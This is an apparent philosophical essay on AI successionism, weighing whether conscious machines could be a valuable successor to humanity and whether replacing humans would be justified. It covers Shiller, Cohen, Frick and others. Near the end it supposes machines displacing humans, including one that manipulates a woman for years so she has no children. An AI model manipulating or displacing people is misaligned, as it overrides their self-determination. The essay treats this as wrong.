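Yudkowsky says that a good future needs "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals". He would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings with goals he could never understand, but he thinks it won't come about unless human values guide the way there, because machines without those values would have no reason to create it. So he treats inheritance as a cause of a valuable future, which would be just as good if something else had produced it.

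In a thought experiment by Christiano, people simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. They test whether its members are nice, and in particular whether they would hand over control to another civilisation in the same way rather than risk extinction. If so, people show them the real world and hand over control of it. These creatures would owe nothing to Homer or the Beatles, but they could be conscious, happy, inventive and kind. If their world would be worthless because they had no human ancestors, then any alien civilisation in another galaxy would be worthless too, which is hard to believe.

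Descent from humans isn't sufficient either, since the factories could come straight from human engineering. Some people would still prefer descendants, more out of loyalty than because the world would be better. In *Why I am not a successionist*, the author prefers family to random people with similar traits, and wouldn't replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. The essay accepts very gradual change as long as each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. Forethought's newsletter responds to the fear that a machine future would be alien by pointing out that human values would drift too. Each generation's endorsement is only partly reassuring if a series of small, approved steps can still lead somewhere people today would reject.

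Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to put a number on this kind of attachment. For an agent with the pattern *u*, meaning roughly its character, memories and relationships, he proposes that it has reason to maximise

*S*ᵤ = Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*) · *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of a being *i*, and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is the share of the pattern that this being carries, from 0 to 1. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they split the credit for it.

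Suppose one computer copy of Anna, with a wellbeing of 10, is all that remains of her pattern. Her total is 1 × 10 = 10. If there are a thousand identical copies, each with a wellbeing of 10, each gets a weight of one thousandth, so the total is still 10. A utilitarian would count 10,000. Hendrycks compares the copies to the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, 999 of which could be shredded without losing the play.

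That is right about the pattern, but a book can't enjoy anything. If a thousand copies of Anna each enjoy breakfast, there seem to be a thousand enjoyable breakfasts. The formula is meant to tell Anna what she has reason to care about, not how good the copied world is. It also gives her no reason to care about a blissful stranger who carries none of her pattern. She would therefore be indifferent between the artists' world and the factories if neither contained anything of her, whereas many people do care what happens to strangers.

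### The last man and the trees

Everything so far assumes that a valuable world needs minds. The Australian philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) attacked this assumption in "Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?" (1973). He imagined the last man alive painlessly destroying every living thing he can, with no humans left to miss what he destroys. Routley thought this was plainly wrong, but what he took to be the basic principle of Western ethics permits it, because that principle lets people do as they like if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves.

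The animals complicate the example, because a fox that could have enjoyed another summer loses something when the last man kills it. The example is clearer if only plants are left and he sets fire to the last redwood forest before he dies. If burning it is wrong even though the trees feel nothing, perhaps the forest had value without anyone to value it.

Another explanation is that people disapprove of the man. Burning down a forest for no reason is spiteful, and spite is ugly even when it harms nobody. To tell these explanations apart, suppose that lightning starts the fire a week after his death. People who think this is just as great a pity agree with Routley about the forest, while those who don't mind were objecting to the man's behaviour. I suspect many people would be somewhere in between, and it is hard to tell how much of their regret comes from picturing the trees, and so imagining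 themselves there to see them.

Routley's defenders can say that a tree has a good of its own, because it can thrive or wither, and drought is bad for it whether or not it feels anything. But the same might be true of the factories, if they repair themselves, take in energy and build new factories. Samuel Butler called machines a new kingdom of life, and on this view he may have been right in a way that matters morally. Anyone who wants to defend the forest but not the factories has to find some other difference, such as the forest's wildness or the many millions of years it has existed.

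The disagreement would matter in practice. Barnett observes that most people want to keep natural habitats as they are, and that machines less attached to nature could cover protected land with data centres running immense numbers of conscious AIs. A utilitarian might see this as an enormous gain, but someone who agrees with Routley would see it as the same kind of destruction as the last man's, on a larger scale.

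The wild Earth has animals as well as trees, so it contains minds. It is unclear whether life there is good for them. A female frog can lay thousands of eggs in her life, and if the number of frogs stays the same, only about two of her young survive to breed. Most of the others die early, and many are eaten. If tadpoles feel much, the wild Earth might contain more suffering than pleasure, and someone who cares only about welfare might prefer the factories.

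### Good worlds that aren't progress

A world can be valuable without being better than the one before it. The table shows who would likely call each world valuable, and who would call it progress compared with the human world.

| World | Valuable according to | Progress according to |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | People who prize intelligence or complexity for its own sake | People who measure progress by complexity or output |
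| Contented minds | People who think pleasure is good | People who count only total pleasure, if there is more of it than before |
| Conscious artists | Nearly everyone who thinks conscious minds matter | People who rank these lives above human ones |
| Copied humans | Nearly everyone who thinks the copies are conscious | Few people, if life goes on as before |
| Wild Earth | People who value nature for itself, or think wild animals have good lives | People who judge by the recovery of plants and animals |

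The copied world is the simplest example of a valuable world without progress. If the human world was worth 10 and the copies live equally good lives, their world is also worth 10, so there has been no progress. The copies could make progress later, for instance by curing depression, but their world is already valuable. The contented world could go on for a million years without progress, and on a view that values only pleasure, each year would be as good as the last.

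It is harder to tell whether the artists' world would make progress. Later machines might paint better than earlier ones, or only differently, which is how Picasso saw painters since Lascaux. We can call their world valuable without deciding which. It might be progress for art or for conscious life, but not for humanity, which would no longer exist.

Progress can also lead to a world that isn't valuable. Bostrom uses "progress" to mean the long trend towards more complexity, knowledge and consciousness. He then shows that complexity could keep rising while consciousness vanished, so someone who still measured progress by complexity would conclude that the factory world had made more progress than ever.

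A change can improve the world and still leave it worth nothing. Suppose the misery of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good about the present, so that the world today is worth −5. Replacing it with unfeeling factories worth 0 would be an improvement of 5. Someone who believed this could call the change progress, but she would have no reason to call the factories a worthy successor, because an empty planet would also be worth 0.

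## Whether a valuable successor would justify replacing humanity

A world of conscious machines that loved their lives and made great art would be good. It might still be no better than the human world, and even if it were better, that wouldn't show that anyone may replace humanity with machines. Philosophers often illustrate this last point with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs into them. Five people would live instead of one, but most people think it would be wrong to kill him.

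A successionist has to show that the successor's world would be good, that the change would be an improvement, and that it is morally permissible to bring it about. Few have tried to argue for all three claims step by step.

### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), did try, several years before he and his colleagues weighed the evidence for consciousness in language models. His argument is roughly this:

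1. People will be able to build conscious machines whose lives are much better than human lives.
2. The Earth's resources are limited, and such machines would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations will be.
4. Humanity could die out gradually at a comparatively low cost to the people alive.
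5. So people should let humanity die out and leave the Earth's resources to the machines.

Shiller doesn't want anybody to use force. He imagines that people have machines instead of children, or that each generation is much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for them to do as a species.

He thinks human lives fall far short of what a life could be. Evolution shaped bodies for survival, not happiness, so people get sick and old, want things they can't have, and are often cruel to each other. Engineers starting from scratch could leave all this out.

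Hardship may give lives a depth that perfect ones would lack. Shiller replies that parents don't teach their children to waste money so that solvency will mean more to them later. If some imperfections do make a life better, engineers could build them in, and he is willing to give machines gambling problems or bad luck in love if it helps. Obstacles put there on purpose would seem to count too, since a machine with a quick temper would have to struggle with it just as much as a man who inherited his from his father.

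People could also improve themselves instead of building replacements. Shiller expects this to be harder, because nobody designed the human body for easy repair, and even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. Shiller calls this doubt very reasonable but points out that it does not settle the moral question, since people may one day understand minds better. But that possibility also suggests waiting until they do.

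Suppose the Earth has a million years left. A human year is worth 10, and a machine year is worth 100 if the machines are conscious and 0 if they aren't, with an even chance of each. People could replace themselves with machines now, or spend a thousand years finding out whether machines are conscious and then choose. The table gives the total value in millions.

| | Machines are conscious | Machines feel nothing | Expected total |
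|---|---|---|---|
| Replace humanity now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait a thousand years, then choose | 99.9 | 10 | 55 |
| Never replace humanity | 10 | 10 | 10 |

So even someone who cares only about total value should wait, unless waiting carries more than about a 9 percent risk of losing everything. But this argument supports only delay. If the machines turn out to be conscious, they come out ahead by ten to one on these figures, and anyone who still wants to keep humanity needs a different reason.

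### Whether the happiest should come next

Machines that nobody builds aren't deprived of anything, so it is hard to see how humans could owe it to them to give up the planet. Shiller answers with the example of global warming. If people go on burning coal, it will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born. Those people will have a worse climate, but they would never have existed without the coal, so it hasn't made them worse off if their lives are worth living. Most people still think it is wrong to ruin the climate, so they must care how well off future generations are, whoever is in them.

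Shiller then asks why people should have strong reasons to avoid a worse future but none to create a better one. He adds that if only the harms counted, people could hardly do anything, since almost every large policy does some harm in the distant future.

This is a good reply to those who think people owe future generations nothing. But someone can want the next generation to be well off, whoever they are, without thinking that the happiest candidates should be chosen as the next generation. Shiller compares his view to Julian Savulescu's principle that, of the children they could have, parents should choose the one likely to have the best life. A couple could follow this principle when choosing an embryo and still refuse to stay childless so that happier strangers could have their house. Shiller would say that the machines would be humanity's children too, and that it makes no moral difference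 what children are made of.

Finns often come top in international surveys of happiness. If they also produced more happiness per acre, Shiller's reasoning would seem to imply that it would be better if other nations died out to make room for more Finns. He could answer that the difference between nations is too small to justify a nation's extinction, whereas machines might be ten times as happy as humans. But even if Finns were ten times as happy as Swedes, I doubt that many Swedes would agree to die out to make room for them, though they would be glad for the Finns.

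In a footnote, Shiller extends his reasoning to animals and finds it about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for happy machines.

### What it would cost

Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and the machines. Scheffler would expect them to lose heart anyway. But Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because something like human life would go on after they died. If he is right, people have a reason to build machines, but they could get this benefit and still have human grandchildren.

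Shiller's plan would be hardest on people who want children. He accepts that they may have a right to decide for themselves whether to have them, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from doing so. But a voluntary plan would end in extinction only if practically everyone joined it. If 99 percent of 8 billion people agreed, the other 80 million could go on having children, and humanity would survive.

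Shiller considers whether humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity. He mostly thinks machines could be more diverse than humans, but he also concedes that people could keep a small number of humans in small communities. Suppose machines could produce 100 units of well-being with all the Earth's resources. If humans kept 1 percent of those resources, the machines could still produce about 99 units. Even if human lives were worth nothing, letting them continue would reduce the total by only 1 percent, and by less if the machines could also settle the moons of Jupiter. Shiller's premises therefore support a much smaller human population, but they give hardly any reason to go further and let humanity go extinct.

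### Keeping what is already there

Someone might accept that the machines would be happier, wiser and kinder than humans and still want to keep humanity. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen explained how this could be reasonable by defending a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them.

Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his career. It became round and dingy, and he would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for one of exactly the same shape and colour. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, discusses the eraser as an example of what Cohen called personal value. It mattered to Cohen because of its history with him, and other people had little reason to care about it.

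Other things give everyone a reason to keep them. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes a passage in which Cohen imagines a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this person mistreats the statue, because he cares only about how much beauty there is and not about the beautiful thing itself. Another of Cohen's favourite examples was his own college, All Souls. A fellow could admit that a better college might stand on the same site and still not want the old one pulled down.

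Humanity could be worth keeping in the same way, even if a better species were possible. Cohen admitted that such conservatism is "an expensive taste", since conservatives forgo improvements. He didn't think the bias should always outweigh other considerations, so its strength matters.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses the bias as an extra value Δ(*x*) that a thing *x* has because it exists. People should then replace *x* with *y* only if

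*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

If humanity is worth 10 and its extra value is 3, a successor must be worth more than 13 to justify replacing it. A successor worth 12 would fall short, but successionists usually promise one worth closer to 100, which would be enough.

Bader also objects that if machines worth 12 replaced humanity anyway, they too would gain extra value by existing. If that extra value were also 3, the machines would be worth 15, and people who had dreaded exchanging humanity's 13 for the machines' 12 would have to be glad of the change afterwards. He suggests thinking of existing things as having a status that others must respect, rather than additional value.

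People already see each other as irreplaceable. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him twice as many animals as before and ten more children. Nebel (2015) points out in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that once a man has a family, killing his children and replacing them with more is no improvement. The new animals may make up for the ones Job lost, but however much he loves his new children, they can't make up for those who died. He can love them and still wish, without inconsistency, that the others had lived.

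This is an excellent reason not to kill anyone to make room for machines. It applies less clearly if humanity ends without anyone being killed. In that case, the only thing people lose before its time is humanity itself, which is more like an institution such as All Souls College than like one of Job's children.

### New Coke

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers were furious, and the company had to bring back the old one. Nebel uses this as an example of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer something because it is already in place. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen merely turned this bias into a theory.

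Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the Reversal Test to detect status quo bias. People who don't want technology to make humans more intelligent, but don't want humans to become less intelligent either, have to explain why the present level is the best. If they can't, they are probably just attached to what they are used to.

Nebel agrees that Cohen's view favours the status quo, but he denies that this is always irrational. If there is reason to preserve existing valuable things, a person can oppose both raising and lowering intelligence without thinking that the present level is ideal, because either change would damage something valuable, such as people's present way of life. But Nebel acknowledges that he has no new argument for Cohen's principle. His argument that the bias can be rational assumes the principle, so it can't also support it.

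A different reversal shows what a person is attached to. In this one, kind and clever machines have always lived on Earth, and somebody now proposes to let them die out so that humans can have the planet. A conservative in Cohen's sense should defend the machines, because they were there first. Someone who would still prefer humans is loyal to humans rather than conservative. I suspect most people who oppose succession would feel some of both attachments.

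Cohen's principle also applies to too many things. Nebel points out that nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to keep a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. He suggests that the reason to preserve a thing has to come from what is good *for* that thing. Things can be good for a person but not for a pleasure, and Nebel thinks they may also be good for a friendship or a work of art.

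If this is right, humans differ in an important way from machines that don't exist yet, because ending something can be bad for it, but a thing that never exists can't be worse off for not existing. However, it is unclear whether anything can be good for humanity itself, as opposed to the people in it. Nebel thinks a friendship can be better off for lasting longer, even though a chalk drawing on a pavement may be meant to fade. Humanity seems more like the friendship, since nobody designed it to be temporary.

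Matthes raises another problem for Cohen. Everything has its own history, even an umbrella, but a person whose umbrella is stolen wants only another umbrella. An irreplaceable thing must be valuable in some way that its substitutes wouldn't be. Humanity's link with its own past could be valuable in this way. People who visit the caves at Lascaux are looking at the work of their own kind, possibly their own ancestors, and machines could admire the paintings but not as the work of their own kind.

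*Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* suggests that even people who only want the best outcome can treat historical significance as valuable for its own sake and count its loss as one harm among others. On this view, humanity's history is a reason to keep humanity, though something else could outweigh it. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) explains the reason to keep things by the pain people feel when they are cut off from what they are attached to. This reason is easy to understand, but it would protect humanity only while there were people who minded losing it.

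### If humanity is valuable for its own sake

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy lives would be lived. The other is that humanity has final value, much as great works of art do, and that the proper response is to keep humanity going. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick with Cohen because both treat humanity as something to conserve.

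Tigers show the difference between the two reasons. People who value tigers want the species to survive, but they don't want as many tigers as possible or calculate how much happiness each extra tiger would add. Someone who values humanity in this way can think human extinction would be dreadful, yet have no preference between a population of 2 billion and one of 10 billion. She also doesn't have to believe that every additional happy person makes the world better.

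This gives people a reason to avoid extinction and to reject the final step of Shiller's plan. It doesn't give any particular couple a duty to have children, as long as enough others do. It also isn't a reason to avoid building machines if humans and machines can live side by side.

If humanity has final value because people can reason, make music and care about right and wrong, then machines that did all this would have it too, and Frick's argument wouldn't put humans above them. Defending the choice to keep humanity would also require Cohen's idea that there is a reason to keep valuable things that already exist which doesn't apply to possible ones.

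It is also unclear what would count as preserving humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick ends by asking what the survival of humanity means but doesn't settle it. A few thousand humans in a well-run reserve would keep the species going. Yet much of what people admire in humanity, such as its laws and its voyages, came from people running their own affairs. If the humans in the reserve could no longer do that, the species would survive without part of what made it admirable.

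Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it at some point, so those generations may face a tragic choice between the two. If so, whether they should make way for a successor depends on how far people are justified in putting their own kind first.

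### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery thinks people may favor humanity even over a valuable successor. In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), she likens loyalty to humanity to loyalty to one's family. She grants that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to defend, and she attributes her own preference for humans to biology.

Shiller thinks such attachments lead to a bias like the one people have towards their own sex or race, but Williams regarded loyalty to one's species as a perfectly good ethical idea. Loyalty wrongs people when it denies them something they have as much claim to as anyone else, as when a landlord turns away black tenants. A father who would rather bring up his own daughter than a cleverer stranger wrongs nobody. Machines that don't exist have no claim to the Earth, so Panickssery doesn't wrong them by declining to make way for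 them. If they did exist and could suffer, her preference wouldn't entitle her to mistreat them.

A preference like Panickssery's gives reasons only to people who share it. Cohen and Frick could say that the AI researcher who was fine with no humans surviving fails to see something valuable, as would a man who wanted to burn a Vermeer. Panickssery can't say that, but she can say that he has no right to decide the matter for her family.

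In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that the view that a valuable successor would justify replacing humanity spreads because it comforts people, by making the replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. For example, a programmer who fears that his work might cause human extinction will feel less troubled if he can see that outcome as progress.

This explanation may well be partly right. But one can explain attachment to humanity in the same way. Natural selection favoured parents who cared more for their own children than for others, and nations and religions have encouraged people to extend such feelings to larger groups. One could even say that some people believe AI will kill everyone because it is exciting to know a terrible secret. If explaining why people hold a belief were enough to refute it, all of these beliefs would be false, even though some contradict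 each other.

An explanation of this kind does affect how strongly other people's agreement supports a view. In the 1960s, cigarette company employees had good reason to hope that smoking was harmless, so their opinion was poor evidence that it was. Only studies of smokers, however, could show that it wasn't. Likewise, we would learn little about whether succession is good if many people at AI companies came to favour it. We also learn little about this from most people's fondness for humanity.

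Kulveit also argues against succession directly. He says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for whatever form is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Shiller's argument could be misused in this way. It concerns machines carefully designed to flourish and a humanity that leaves willingly, so it does not support companies that race each other to build powerful machines and hope for the best.

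### Leaving and being pushed

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong for machines, or people using them, to kill humans to make room for better lives. It is harder to say whether anything would be wrong with extinction if nobody killed anyone.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts the possible answers into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Further-loss views add that the end of humanity is itself a loss, and pro-extinctionist views hold that extinction would be for the better. Shiller takes a pro-extinctionist view if the machines that replace humanity are good enough, whereas Frick thinks there is a further loss.

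Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a conclusion close to an equivalence view in a 2017 article, whose abstract appears in *Extinction* (2023). She writes as a contractualist, judging an act roughly by whether the people it affects could reasonably object. On this view, human extinction can be wrong because it brings pain, death or psychological trauma to people who exist, but not because civilisation is lost or millions of people will never be born.

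Contractualism gives a plausible account of when someone has been wronged. If every couple freely decided not to have children and nobody minded, there would be no victim. But people who want humanity to continue wouldn't wrong anyone either, because machines that nobody has built can't object. So contractualism permits humanity to die out voluntarily but doesn't require it to.

The justification then depends on whether people really chose not to have children. If a government secretly put a contraceptive in the water, humanity would end quietly, but the government would have terribly violated people's rights. Other cases are less clear. Suppose machines run most businesses and buy up so much land that young couples can't afford a flat with a second bedroom. Nobody forces these couples to stay childless, but they resemble tenants who leave because the landlord has tripled the rent. If they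 would have had children under fair conditions, the machines have displaced them.

Persuasion raises a similar problem. A woman who reads Shiller, thinks it over for a year and decides not to have children has made her own choice. It would be different if a machine that wanted the land had spent twenty years as her closest friend and gradually put her off having children.

Nobody can consent to extinction for everybody else. The few people who told Coleman and colleagues that human extinction would be good are free not to have children, but they have no authority over others. More people might have agreed if they had been asked about happy machines taking humanity's place, but even 90 percent couldn't decide for the rest, because a majority's authority to raise a family's taxes doesn't extend to deciding that the family should have no descendants.

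Ruxandra Teslo's defence of human self-determination is relevant to replacement, although the people she met in San Francisco mostly talked about machines ruling over living humans. A benevolent ruler might give people everything they need except control over their own future. Without that control, they could no longer freely decide to die out, because their survival would depend on what the ruler provided and allowed. So anyone who hopes that humanity will one day step aside by choice has a reason to oppose handing power to machines first.

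If the machines were conscious, they would have rights too. People wouldn't be justified in switching them off to get land back, any more than the machines would be justified in getting rid of people. Refusing to make room for a successor is therefore much easier to justify before it exists, just as a couple can decide not to have a child but can't get rid of one they already have.
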